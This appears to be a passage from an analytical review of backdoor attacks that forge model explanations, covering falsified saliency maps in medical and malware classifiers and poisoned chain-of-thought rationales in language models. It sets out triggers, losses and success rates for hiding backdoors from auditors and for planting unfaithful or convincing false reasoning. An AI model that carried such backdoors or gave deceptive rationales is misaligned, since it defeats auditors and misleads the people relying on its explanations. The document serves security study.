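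The success rate is the share of triggered images for which P falls below a threshold. For each network and method, the researchers looked at maps from successive stages of training and chose a value below which the maps seemed sufficiently altered. The rates therefore depend on their judgement, and 80 per cent for one method is not strictly comparable with 80 per cent for another.

On the X-rays, the original network had an AUROC of 0.837 without the trigger and 0.818 with it.

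| Method and version | Success, method attacked alone (%) | Success, all three attacked together (%) | AUROC on clean scans, attacked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, targeted | 83.7 | 96.8 | 0.837 |
| Grad-CAM, untargeted | 88.0 | 96.7 | 0.828 |
| SimpleGrad, targeted | 75.0 | 79.5 | 0.822 |
| SimpleGrad, untargeted | 63.1 | 96.0 | 0.831 |
| VisualBackProp, targeted | 94.0 | 100.0 | 0.836 |
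| VisualBackProp, untargeted | 99.2 | 99.1 | 0.836 |

AUROC on clean scans fell by at most 0.015. A hospital without a clean model for comparison would have no reason to be suspicious of a score of 0.822.

Results on the bird photographs were more uneven. Attacks on Grad-CAM succeeded on at least 98 per cent of triggered photographs and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points; on ResNet50, accuracy rose slightly. Attacks on SimpleGrad succeeded on between 44 and 79 per cent, and the largest drop in accuracy was on VGG19, from 80.6 to 73.3 per cent. A buyer who knew what such networks normally achieve on this dataset might notice a drop that large.

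Fang and Choromanska report that over 90 per cent of the maps for clean images remained correct. They define a clean map as correct if it does not meet the criterion for an altered one, so a map that had drifted from the original without reaching the border would still count as correct. The percentage therefore does not measure such drift, although the loss penalises it.

### Attacking several methods together

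The joint attack adds up the penalties P for the three explanation methods. On the X-rays, success rates rose or stayed about the same, even though the same weights had to produce three false maps. The AUROC on clean scans was 0.835 for the targeted version and 0.836 for the untargeted one. The success rate of the targeted attack on SimpleGrad rose from 43.5 to 95.7 per cent on ResNet50 but fell from 79.1 to 53.7 per cent on VGG19.

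Fang and Choromanska do not explain the gains. They also changed the weights α and β for the joint attack, so better settings may account for part of the improvement. Still, an adversary who can list the methods a client might use can prepare for all of them in one training run, at least when there are only three methods.

The researchers also swapped the two losses to train networks that gave false maps by default and correct maps only when the trigger was present. They propose this as a form of access control, with the trigger as a key for paying or authorised users. If an adversary used it, every auditor without the key would study false maps. On the X-rays, between 45 and 99.9 per cent of the maps for ordinary scans met the criterion for an altered map.

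They also illustrate the attack on a table of credit card customers. The trigger was setting education and marital status to unknown. For ordinary customers, the most important features for predicting default were credit balance and payment history. For customers with the trigger, the most important feature was sex. An adversary can thus make a model look biased as well as fair.

### Changing the prediction and the map

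Noppel and colleagues call the earlier attack preliminary and state that theirs significantly surpasses it. The two papers use different datasets and measures of success, so readers cannot confirm this by comparing their figures. The later attack is a clear advance in that it can change the prediction and the explanation at the same time.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, and a small network, ResNet20, which classified 91.9 per cent of the test images correctly before the attack. The trigger was a 4×4-pixel white square with a black edge in the bottom right corner. For attacks on the prediction, the adversary's target class was "automobile". The attacks targeted gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. Relevance-CAM weights feature maps as Grad-CAM does but takes the weights from relevance propagation.

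The metric was the mean squared error between the model's explanation map and the target map, after rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For methods with one value per pixel, such as Grad-CAM, this error equals 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two maps. Identical maps have an error of 0, and unrelated maps have an error of about 2.

| Attack | Accuracy without trigger (%) | Result with trigger (%) | Map error: gradient saliency | Map error: Grad-CAM | Map error: Relevance-CAM |
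|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving, map shows a square | 91.3–91.7 | 81.6–89.3 still correct | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Dual, map shows a square | 91.7 | 100 "automobile" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dual, map shows a fixed random pattern | 91.5–91.7 | 100 "automobile" | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dual, map inverted | 91.0–91.6 | 99.6–100 "automobile" | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Explanation-preserving | 90.9–91.6 | 99.8–100 "automobile" | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

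Accuracy on clean images fell by at most one percentage point. On triggered images, the prediction-preserving attack lowered accuracy by about 3 points for Grad-CAM and 10 for gradient saliency. Forcing the prediction as well as the map was easier because every triggered image then has the same label and map, so the network only has to recognise the trigger. In the prediction-preserving attack, it must also keep classifying the object.

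The explanation-preserving attack matters most for an auditor, and it has the best evidence that the map is false. Adding the square makes the model classify nearly every image as an "automobile", so the square causes the prediction, but the map hardly differs from the one for the unmarked image. For Grad-CAM, the error between the two maps is 0.11, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.94. Noppel and colleagues also trained an ordinary backdoor in the same setting. Grad-CAM's highlighted region had an average overlap with the trigger of 0.71 for the ordinary backdoor and 0.001 for the disguised one, so the explanation term hid the trigger, not a weakness of Grad-CAM.

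They have no equivalent evidence for the prediction-preserving attack, and Fang and Choromanska have none for theirs. In both attacks the prediction stays correct, and neither team covered parts of a triggered image to find out which ones the model used. For gradient saliency, the map is arguably still accurate, because the manipulated network does react to tiny changes at the highlighted pixels. The error is in treating this sensitivity as the reason for the prediction.

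The inverted maps were less successful than the prediction results suggest. Their errors are above 1, many times larger than in the other attacks. The researchers attribute these errors to the large areas that have to change, and judge by eye that the attacks on Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM worked well. They concede that the attack on gradient saliency did not reliably reach the target. Gradient saliency maps consist of scattered bright points, so a large, evenly bright area is hard to produce.

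Gradient saliency also failed under one of the two distance measures, structural dissimilarity, which approximates human perception and equals 0.5 when two images have no structure in common. In one experiment, the adversary planted four triggers, each meant to produce its own shape on the map. With structural dissimilarity, gradient saliency scored between 0.49 and 0.50 for all four, so the maps had almost no structure in common with their targets. With the other measure, squared error, the scores were between 0.18 and 0.25. An adversary who runs the training can see such a failure before delivering the model and switch measures.

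A joint attack on the three methods worked here too. In its explanation-preserving version, the model classified every triggered image as an "automobile", and the map errors were 0.07, 0.14 and 0.76, roughly the same spread as in the separate attacks. The accuracy figures for this experiment deserve less weight because some reach 95 or 96 per cent, well above the original model's 91.9, and the paper doesn't explain why.

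On a second dataset, of German traffic signs, the dual and explanation-preserving attacks changed the prediction in at least 99.9 per cent of cases. Accuracy on clean signs fell from 98.4 per cent to between 95.9 and 97.8 per cent.

### Android malware with a harmless explanation

Noppel and colleagues used a dual attack to get malware past an analyst who would notice malicious features in the explanation. Their dataset had 129,728 Android apps, 12,735 of them malicious, and they trained a small network on features such as permissions, system calls and web addresses. The training apps dated from 2014 and the test apps from the next two years, so the network had to detect newer malware, as it would in practice.

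The trigger was a set of ten web addresses that rarely occurred in the training apps. Adding an address to an app does not affect how the app runs, and the address need not exist. The target explanation was the ten features most common in harmless apps. The researchers trained on the squared error of the gradient scores but measured success by the ten highest-ranked features, which they took to be about as many as an analyst can easily examine.

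In each of ten repetitions, all malicious apps with the trigger passed as harmless. On average, 99.9 per cent of the top ten features matched the target list. For one malicious app, the original list began with permission to draw windows over other apps and a signal that the user has removed a program. With the addresses added, the list contained permission to use the internet and the entry that puts an app's icon on the start screen, both of which almost any app might have.

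The manipulated detector behaved differently on ordinary apps, even though its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely moved, from 0.679 to 0.672. Precision, the share of alarms that are justified, fell from 0.659 to 0.574, while recall, the share of malware detected, rose from 0.700 to 0.810. These averages imply that the new detector raised about a third more alarms than the old one. Noppel and colleagues write that the new models favour the verdict "harmless", which does not fit these numbers. A company that replaced a working detector with this one would probably notice the extra alarms, even if it had no reason to connect them with an attack, but a first-time buyer would have no earlier detector for comparison.

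### A poisoned dataset that ordinary training would ignore

Fang and Choromanska describe their adversary as someone who creates a poisoned dataset by adding a trigger to images and "assigning the perturbed saliency maps to them". In their algorithm, however, each poisoned entry contains only a triggered image and its true label. The false map exists only inside the loss function, which the adversary evaluates while training the network, so the clinic could not carry out this attack just by submitting doctored files.

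If the supplier received the same set and trained on it with cross-entropy alone, the poison would do little harm and might help. Correctly labeled X-rays with moiré stripes would teach the network to read scans despite the stripes. Developers add distorted copies of images to their training data to make networks robust to distortion in the same way.

Without the explanation term, the data for the prediction-preserving attack of Noppel and colleagues are equally harmless. The data for their other two types of attack carry false labels, so ordinary training would still plant a backdoor, but the explanation map could show the trigger.

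Both attacks therefore require an adversary who controls the training process. The 2023 paper explicitly assumes full control over the learning process, and *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* implies it by referring to users who download the attacker's model. Noppel's table of published attacks likewise lists this second attack as a manipulation of the model, not the dataset, so a hospital that buys a finished model gets no protection from inspecting every contributed scan. It could prevent the attack by training on the same scans with its own code.

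### From samples to the whole system

Noppel sorts attackers by what they can alter: the input, the dataset, the model or the entire system, including the output of the explanation method. Dividing the dataset and model categories into finer levels of access shows at which level an attacker can begin to control explanations.

At the lowest level of access, an adversary can alter training samples but not their labels. With only this access and detailed knowledge of the network, Zhang and colleagues moved the explanation map of one known image part of the way toward the target.

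An adversary who also controls the labels can plant an ordinary backdoor, as Nwadike and colleagues did in an X-ray classifier, or use the attack by Artelt and colleagues on counterfactual explanations. Both attacks change the model's predictions, which changes the explanations too.

An adversary who controls the loss can prescribe the explanation map for inputs that nobody has seen yet. The two attacks with an explanation term depend on this control. In principle, an adversary could control the loss and nothing else, for example by altering the training code that an honest supplier runs, but they would have to choose the settings without seeing how the trained model turns out. Fang and Choromanska used values of α from 0.5 to 100 and of β from 0.01 to 8, depending on the network and the explanation method. Noppel and colleagues searched for a suitable λ and learning rate by comparing finished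 models.

An adversary who controls the final weights can make that search, discard failed attempts and deliver the best model. They need not have done the original training, because both attacks begin with a finished network. An intruder could copy the hospital's classifier, fine-tune it on suitable X-rays and put it back. Noppel et al. mention replacing a model during an intrusion as one practical route. Heo et al. and Dimanov et al. also altered the weights of trained models, but they used no trigger, so the explanations changed for ordinary inputs.

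Some attacks on predictions require much less access to the weights. Noppel lists attacks that flip a few bits in the stored model and others that take effect only after someone compresses it. He expects researchers could devise similar attacks on explanations.

An adversary who changes the architecture can deliver something other than the agreed network. Slack et al. combined a biased model with a harmless one that answers only the artificial inputs LIME generates. A client who specified the network and checked its layers could rule this out. The check would not expose either attack that uses an explanation term, because both leave the architecture unchanged.

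The strongest adversary runs the whole system and can return any explanation. Noppel describes an attack by Aïvodji and co-authors in which the operator keeps a biased model for decisions, trains a set of unbiased substitutes, and explains each decision with a substitute that reaches a similar result. This adversary does not have to differentiate an explanation method or plant anything in the weights. The attack works only while the client accepts explanations from the operator. If the hospital receives the weights and computes Grad-CAM on its own machines, the supplier can no longer use this attack and has to manipulate the model instead.

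A higher step does not automatically include the ones below it. Noppel points out that someone who manipulates the system cannot necessarily change training data that another party holds. For example, a company that hosts a bank's credit model could overwrite every explanation the bank sees without handling the records the bank used to train it.

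## Explanations that the model writes itself

Many language models learn to write explanations from training texts that contain them, whereas ordinary image collections contain no saliency maps for a clinic to falsify. Suppose the supplier also sells a model that reads a patient's notes and writes a diagnosis with an explanation. The clinic can contribute a case with a correct diagnosis and a false explanation, and ordinary training will teach the model both.

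A written rationale is a text in which a model gives grounds for its answer. If the model writes the reasoning step by step before answering, the text is called a chain of thought. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a typical way to train such a model. Each example pairs a patient's case x with a text that contains the reasoning and then the diagnosis. The model learns to reproduce the whole text, word by word, by minimising

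−Σ log p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the t-th word (strictly, a token, which may be part of a word) and p is the probability that the model gives it. If the model gives a word in a false reason a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.3 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts this to 0.1. The explanation is now part of the ordinary loss, so the clinic doesn't have to differentiate an explanation method or know the network's architecture.

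### False reasons and unfaithful reasons

A model's rationale can contain false claims about the world. *Layer of Truth* (2025) trained language models further on texts with false facts and then asked them to explain their answers. One model wrote that helium has the atomic number 4 because its nucleus has four protons (it has two). The model may have relied on that belief, in which case its explanation is faithful even though it is false.

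A rationale is unfaithful if it misstates what the answer depended on. The supplier's model might diagnose pneumonia because the notes contain the code of a particular ward, yet write that the patient has a fever and a crackling sound in one lung. Both statements may be true, in which case a doctor who checks the rationale against the notes will find no error. Someone has to rerun the model without the ward code to find the omission. If the diagnosis changes, it depended on the code, which the rationale didn't mention.

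The claim that poisoning made a rationale unfaithful implies that the model would have stated its reasons more faithfully without it. Testing this requires a second model trained the same way but without the poison.

Comparison with an unpoisoned model is necessary because unpoisoned models also give unfaithful reasons. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Chen and co-authors on problematic hints that had influenced the model. The chain of thought left out these hints 59 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 81 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Suppose an unpoisoned model leaves out the real reason in 59 of 100 cases and a poisoned one in 70. The poisoning then accounts for the 11 additional cases, but nobody can tell which 11 they are. An auditor who has only the poisoned model cannot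 even calculate the increase.

Ordinary development can also make rationales worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) used medical questions to study distillation, in which a model learns from another model's written reasoning. The answers improved, but the written reasoning became less reliable, even when both chains of thought ended in the correct answer.

In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation*, the larger model that wrote the training texts was given the correct diagnosis beforehand. The researchers instructed it to use the diagnosis explicitly only at the end of its reasoning. For one of the two training sets, they also deleted phrases that revealed the supplied answer. They did not intend to deceive anyone, but the texts read as if the reasoning led to the diagnosis, when the model had the diagnosis from the start. An auditor who found such texts in a training set could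 not tell from their form whether an adversary had written them.

### What an ordinary backdoor does to the rationale

As with saliency maps, a test of a disguised backdoor needs an ordinary backdoor for comparison. Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) provide one in *When Backdoors Speak*. They trained LLaMA 3-8B on 500 clean film reviews and 50 poisoned ones, which had false labels and ended with the trigger word "random". The model misclassified at least 95 per cent of reviews with the trigger and correctly classified 97 per cent of clean reviews. To get an explanation, they had the model complete a sentence that stated its classification and broke off after "because".

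Across the experiments, only about 17 per cent of the explanations for triggered inputs named the trigger as the cause. In one example, the model praised a review that called a film bleak and desperate, explaining that its overall tone suggested an impactful film. So the model's explanations usually do not reveal the trigger, even when the adversary does nothing to hide it.

The model's explanations are less plausible when the trigger word is present. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated their coherence at an average of 4.1 out of 5 for clean reviews and 1.9 for reviews with the trigger word. In a separate test, it distinguished the two kinds of explanation with 97.5 per cent accuracy. An adversary would therefore gain from also poisoning the rationales, mostly by making the false reasons more convincing.

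### Reasoning that solves a different problem

Foerster and colleagues poisoned only the reasoning texts and left the questions and final answers clean. Their adversary uploads either a dataset or a finished model to a public site. The trigger is a particular problem, however the user words it. One such problem asks for the last three digits of x!, and three others ask for the last three digits of products of Fibonacci, Lucas and Mersenne numbers. In a poisoned example, the reasoning starts on one problem, then switches to solving the next one after a claim that the two are equivalent, but the final answer is still correct for the original question.

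The researchers mixed these examples with 1,000 honest ones, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture, and tested it on 400 questions.

| Poisoned share of training set (%) | Reasoning ends on another problem (%) | Answer concerns another problem (%) | Answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 73 |
| 5.7 | 10 | 3 | 67 |
| 10.7 | 31 | 5 | 66 |
| 13.0 | 58 | 12 | 68 |
| 17.4 | 64 | 14 | 68 |

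As the poisoned share rose from 5.7 to 17.4 per cent, diversions became six times as common, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. Some diverted calculations reach the right value by luck, since for many x the factorial and the Fibonacci product both end in 000. This rarely happens with the other substitutions. In many cases, then, the model reasons about one problem and answers a different one. In one published example, its reasoning drifts from 59! to Fibonacci and then Lucas numbers, but it starts its answer again from 59! and ignores the diversion.

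Foerster and colleagues consider this attack weak because it seldom changes the model's answer. They suggest that the model learned to ignore the poisoned reasoning because the correct answer always followed it in training. However, an adversary who wants to change only the explanation wants the answer to stay the same. For that purpose, this is a prediction-preserving attack that requires only altered data, whereas the comparable attacks on saliency maps needed control of the loss.

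It is also fairly clear that the poison caused the unfaithfulness. The diversions were absent at the lowest dose, grew with the dose, and consisted of substitutions that the researchers had planted. A believable false reason that an unpoisoned model might also give would be much harder to trace to the poison. These diversions are not very believable. A reader who knows what a factorial is would probably doubt the claim that it corresponds to a Fibonacci number. Foerster and colleagues did not test whether readers accepted the reasoning.

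The poisoned models mostly performed normally on other tasks. They scored about as well as a model trained the same way without the poison on two benchmarks, of 198 and 500 questions. On a third, a mathematics competition, they all scored lower, between 23 and 37 per cent compared with the unpoisoned model's 43 per cent, though this benchmark has only 30 problems.

### Ten altered examples

In *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), the adversary publishes a reasoning dataset and knows that people will train language models on it, but does not know the architecture, the training settings or whether the victim will train the model further. The poisoned examples keep their questions and correct answers.

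In the main experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues altered 10 of 1,000 training examples so that the reasoning on chemistry problems referred approvingly to a nonexistent textbook. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B on the set. The set contained no questions about study materials for organic chemistry, but when asked about them, the model recommended the book in 79 per cent of its responses. It never did so on unrelated topics. Further training on clean data reduced a similar rate only from 81 to 80 per cent.

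Planting a false belief was harder than planting an advertisement. Ten examples that misdescribed a basic chemistry concept produced the error in 43 per cent of relevant responses. Ten chemistry examples that exaggerated the anonymity of VPNs produced the exaggeration in 22 per cent of responses about online privacy.

Chaudhari and colleagues write that their attack corrupts the reasoning on the target questions, but these rates measure only whether the final response contains the product or the false claim. They give no corresponding rate for the chain of thought. Even if the reasoning mentions the textbook, it may be faithful, because a model that praises a book and then recommends it has stated its grounds, however it acquired them. The experiment shows how little access an adversary needs to change a model's output through its reasoning texts, but not that the stated reasons misrepresent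 the model.

Chaudhari and colleagues report high success rates, whereas Foerster and colleagues found that poisoned reasoning seldom affects the answer. The difference is probably due to which questions had clean answers in the training data. Foerster and colleagues paired each diverted problem with its correct answer, while Chaudhari and colleagues included no clean answers to the questions they targeted.

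### Reasoning that people believe

*DecepChain* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether readers find false reasoning plausible, but with a stronger adversary, who controls the later stages of training, including the reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. Half of the questions in that stage contained the trigger, an innocuous phrase. The four models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

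The largest one solved 89 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems without the trigger and none with it. GPT-4o-mini, which judged only whether the reasoning looked plausible, accepted more than 99 per cent of the manipulated texts on those problems. Fifteen people also judged responses from two of the models and trusted the manipulated ones nearly as often as the honest ones. They had 30 seconds per response and were told not to verify each step, so the result applies to quick reading. A radiologist or auditor who checked the steps might do much better.

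These tests measure whether the answer is wrong and whether the reasoning looks right, but not whether the reasoning is faithful. If a trigger causes the model to make an arithmetic error in its chain of thought and the model reports the resulting number, the text may accurately record how it reached the answer, but it would still leave out that the trigger caused the error.

For comparison, Shen and colleagues also trained the models on the same kind of poisoned examples with the ordinary loss alone, without reinforcement learning, as in a data-only attack. Half the examples carried the trigger and ended in a wrong answer, but on each of the six benchmarks the trigger overturned at most 3 per cent of the answers that the 7-billion-parameter model otherwise got right. Other data might have worked better, since the poisoned texts were the models' own natural mistakes and had little in common.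 Still, a false statement that recurs in the training texts seems much easier to teach through data than a general habit of making convincing errors.

### Which explanation the client reads

An adversary who poisons reasoning texts does not have to guess which saliency method an auditor will choose. If the client reads the chain of thought, the poisoned examples already contain the kind of text the client will see, so not knowing the explanation method does little to limit the adversary.

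Many systems separate the chain of thought from the response that the user sees, and the two can give different reasons. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) put misleading cues into the prompts of unpoisoned models. When a cue corrupted the answer, the chain of thought often disclosed the cue but the visible response rarely did. In the experiment by Foerster and colleagues, the chain of thought was usually misleading while the response was sound, so a client who saw only the response would have missed most of the forged reasoning. The client could also ask the model afterwards to justify its answer, as Ge and colleagues did, and get a third text that the poisoned examples may never have covered.

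The adversary has even less direct control over a feature attribution. An auditor could apply LIME to the words of the patient's notes. If the model relies on the ward code, hiding the code should lower the probability of "pneumonia", whatever the model writes about fever. The poisoned rationale does not directly constrain these scores, for the same reason that altered images do not directly constrain a saliency map. To forge both explanations, the adversary would also have to solve the harder problem of controlling the attribution scores.

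Foerster, Chaudhari, Shen and their colleagues do not report this comparison in their main experiments. The closest evidence comes from Ge and colleagues, who examined attention, the weights with which a language model draws on earlier words as it writes the next one. When the trigger was present, the model attended less to the review and more to the explanation it was writing. A reader of the explanation would not see this sign of trouble inside the model. But the measure averages over all the input words, so it does not identify the trigger, and nobody had trained this model to write false reasons.

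## Not knowing the explanation method at inference time

An adversary who forges saliency maps has to know or guess how the client will compute them, unlike one who poisons written rationales. A threat model could therefore give the adversary control over training but assume they don't know the explanation method at inference time, when the client runs the finished model on new inputs. Whether this restriction stops any attack depends on what the adversary knew during training and how much of the attack must be carried out at inference time.

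### What there is to know, and when

In Noppel and Wressnegger's formula, the adversary's knowledge K can include the explanation method and its settings, but K does not specify when the adversary learns them. The timing matters because a supplier who learns only after delivery that the hospital uses Grad-CAM can no longer add Grad-CAM to the loss function.

| What the adversary may know | On the X-ray classifier | Earliest time |
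|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | Grad-CAM | Before training if the contract names it, otherwise when the hospital chooses |
| Its settings | The layer that Grad-CAM reads | When the hospital sets up the method |
| Architecture | DenseNet-121 | Before training |
| Final weights | The delivered file | At the end of training; a contributing clinic may never see them |
| Training data | The collection of scans | Before training, though a clinic may know only its own scans |
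| Inputs to explain | The scans the auditor examines | Usually at inference, earlier if the adversary makes them |

An explanation method's settings can greatly change the map it produces. Grad-CAM requires a layer and a class to explain. In Noppel's example photograph of a dog and a cat, the map highlights the dog for the class "labrador" and the cat for "tabby cat". SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, requires a noise level and a number of copies. Integrated Gradients requires a reference input.

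SHAP needs background data, a sample of ordinary records that supplies values for the features it hides. Suppose a linear credit model adds 2 points for every €1,000 of income, and an applicant earns €50,000. SHAP gives her income a score of 0 if people in the background data earn €50,000 on average, and 40 if they earn €30,000. If a bank draws the background data from its own customers, the supplier can only estimate what that data contains.

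*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) writes an explanation as e(x) = φ(f, x; R), where R stands for such extra resources. It reviews 25 studies in which adversaries use explanations to copy models or extract private data, rather than forging the explanations. These studies describe the adversary's knowledge as loosely as work on forged explanations does. Researchers call an attack "black-box" if the adversary lacks the model's parameters, even when the service returns a full gradient for every query. In one of the studies, by Milli and co-authors, an adversary needed 10 gradient queries to copy a handwritten-digit classifier with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,000 label-only queries.

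Knowing a method and receiving its output are thus separate advantages. A supplier may know that the hospital uses Grad-CAM but never see a map it produces. A patient who receives a printed map may not know which method produced it.

### Four readings of the restriction

"The adversary does not know the explanation method at inference time" could describe at least four situations.

With training-only knowledge, the supplier knows from the contract that the auditor will use Grad-CAM and trains against it, but cannot run Grad-CAM on the hospital's scans afterwards. With a shortlist, the supplier knows only that the hospital will use one of three methods. With unknown settings, the supplier knows that the hospital will use Grad-CAM but not which layer it will be applied to. With a late choice, the hospital picks a method after delivery and the supplier never learns which.

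As before, the adversary minimises (1 − λ) · CE + λ · E, and only the explanation term E differs between situations.

| Reading | Explanation term E |
|---|---|
| Training-only knowledge | d(h(x; θ), r), for one method h |
| Shortlist | Σⱼ wⱼ · d(hⱼ(x; θ), rⱼ), with weights wⱼ that add up to 1 |
| Unknown settings | The average of d(hₛ(x; θ), rₛ) over settings s, drawn from the adversary's guess p(s) |
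| Late choice | The maximum of d(h(x; θ), rₕ) over all methods h in a set H |

The trigger-based attacks on saliency maps use the first two objectives. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning and Defense Against Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) restate the losses of Noppel's group and list the explanation method among the components, along with the model, the trigger and the target map. Both teams carried out the joint attack, which uses the weighted sum, on three explanation methods at once. Neither team trained with the average over settings or the maximum over methods, which extend the same idea.

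The weighted sum and the maximum can favour different models. Suppose model A has a map error of 0.02 under Grad-CAM and 0.60 under LIME, while model B has 0.35 under both. With equal weights, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.35, so an adversary using the weighted sum prefers A. The maximum is 0.60 for A and 0.35 for B, so an adversary guarding against the worst case prefers B. If an auditor becomes suspicious at an error of 0.40, only B avoids suspicion under both methods.

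Widening the set H eventually makes the problem unsolvable. Suppose H includes a method that replaces the pixels under the black square with the original ones and records whether the diagnosis changes. If the attack changed the diagnosis, restoring the pixels will change it back, so the method will identify the square. To prevent this, the model would have to predict "pneumonia" without the square as well, and the square would no longer be a trigger. (This argument doesn't apply to a prediction-preserving attack, because its trigger leaves the diagnosis unchanged.) An auditor rarely has the unmarked scan, but the example shows that nobody can prepare for every conceivable method. The adversary again has to guess which methods a client might plausibly run, and limit H to those.

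### Why training-only knowledge restricts so little

The case against the restriction, read as training-only knowledge, has three premises.

1. A restriction on the adversary is meaningful only if at least one attack that would otherwise succeed fails because of it.
2. A trigger-based attack runs the explanation method during training and not afterwards. At inference the adversary only adds the trigger.
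3. Training-only knowledge leaves the adversary everything they knew during training.

The restriction therefore does not stop any trigger-based attack. Once a supplier has trained a dual attack against Grad-CAM, triggered scans will produce the same false maps whether or not the supplier still knows the explanation method after delivery.

Oksuz and colleagues use a test much like the first premise to measure how much explanations help a data thief. They subtract the adversary's success without the explanation from its success with it, keeping all other knowledge and the number of queries fixed. By the same measure, a trigger-based adversary gains nothing from knowing the explanation method at inference time.

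The phrase usefully describes an advantage of the attack, but listing it among the limits on the adversary makes the threat model look stricter than it is. Whoever uses the trigger needs no technical knowledge. The supplier's engineer could plant the backdoor, and an accomplice at the hospital who has never heard of saliency maps could place the square on a scan. Using a trigger is also fast. Noppel reports that computing separate perturbations for ten images against Grad-CAM took about 90 seconds on an ordinary graphics card, whereas stamping a trigger on an image takes almost no computation.

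The second premise fits the published trigger-based attacks. In Noppel's description, the adversary has full knowledge of the model but does not use it at inference and only adds the trigger. Knowing the explanation method at inference could still help in some cases. Since one network can hold several triggers, an adversary with a shortlist of methods could plant one trigger for Grad-CAM and another for LIME, then choose between them after learning which method the hospital runs. An adversary could also withhold the trigger if the hospital turned out to use a method they had not prepared for. In both cases, the knowledge helps only because the adversary did not know during training which method the hospital would use.

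The argument also applies to attacks that only poison the training data. Noppel summarises 2024 work in which he and his co-authors attacked LIME and SHAP, and one variant did this. They added labelled samples altered in the same way that LIME alters its copies of an input. Training on these samples directly shapes the model outputs from which LIME computes its scores, whereas a data-only adversary has no such direct influence on gradient maps. When poisoning the data, the adversary must know how LIME makes its copies, but needs nothing from LIME afterwards. Noppel also reports that the attacks carried over to other ways of segmenting and altering the image, so exact settings were not essential. His summary gives no success rates.

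### An attack that needs the method later

Not knowing the explanation method at inference time stops attacks that craft a separate perturbation for each input. The composite attack in Noppel's dissertation is a useful test because it acts during both training and inference. Poisoned data change the prediction, and a perturbation made at inference disguises the explanation.

During training, the adversary manipulates only the data. In the experiments, Noppel copied a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, stamped a small square on the copies and gave them all the same false label. He then trained three networks with the ordinary loss. This stage involves no explanation method.

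At inference, the adversary needs much more. They take a new image x, add the trigger T and look for a perturbation δ that minimises

(1 − λ) · CE(x̃, t; θ) + λ · d(h(x̃; θ), r)

where x̃ is the image with both trigger and perturbation, t is the false class, θ are the weights of the poisoned model, and r is the map the adversary wants for this particular image. The perturbation leaves the trigger's pixels alone and may change every other pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Noppel ran 500 small steps of gradient descent per image. The formula resembles the loss of the supplier who forges explanations in training, except that the weights are now fixed and the adversary varies the image. Both h and θ appear in it, so the adversary has to run the explanation method on the victim's model after delivery.

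The trigger and perturbation together produced the false class every time. The table gives the mean squared error between the resulting map and the desired one. The baseline is an ordinary backdoor with no disguise. "Prepared in training" is the supplier's attack with an explanation term in the loss, which does not let the supplier choose an arbitrary map for each image. The last column shows the results when Noppel gave the finished images to the other poisoned networks.

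| Method and desired map | Backdoor alone | Prepared in training | Composite | Composite, on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, square | 0.291 | 0.182 | 0.112 | 0.280 |
| Gradient saliency, clean model's map | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| Gradient saliency, map of a random image | 0.026 | – | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| Grad-CAM, square | 0.283 | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.278 |
| Grad-CAM, clean model's map | 0.124 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.107 |
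| Grad-CAM, map of a random image | 0.127 | – | 0.001 | 0.110 |

For realistic maps, the composite attack came closer to its target than the attack prepared in training, probably because each perturbation has to work for only one image. For the artificial square on Grad-CAM, the attack prepared in training worked better.

Noppel also measured how much of the trigger remained highlighted when the target map highlighted the opposite corner. When pixels above a threshold of 50 per cent counted as highlighted, Grad-CAM highlighted 95 per cent of the trigger's pixels for the ordinary backdoor, 5 per cent for the composite attack and none for the attack prepared in training. At a threshold of 10 per cent, it still highlighted 39 per cent of the trigger for the composite attack. The adversary cannot alter the trigger itself, and in a related experiment on clean networks Noppel found that maps are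 hardest to forge where the image is left untouched, so the map is hardest to forge over the trigger, the area the attack most needs to hide.

An adversary who does not know the explanation method cannot compute δ, so the composite attack becomes an ordinary backdoor whose trigger Grad-CAM highlights. The restriction therefore limits the adversary with little influence over training but not the supplier, who had full control. This is odd if the threat model is meant to describe a weak adversary.

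### Losing the method or losing the model

The composite attack also shows that training-only knowledge needs a more careful definition. An adversary who knew during training that the hospital would use Grad-CAM still knows it at inference time, and the code for Grad-CAM is public. The restriction therefore has to mean that the adversary can no longer run the method on the delivered model. That assumption is artificial for a supplier who kept a copy of the weights but realistic for a clinic that contributed scans and never saw them. The clinic, however, is stopped by not having the weights rather than by not knowing the explanation method.

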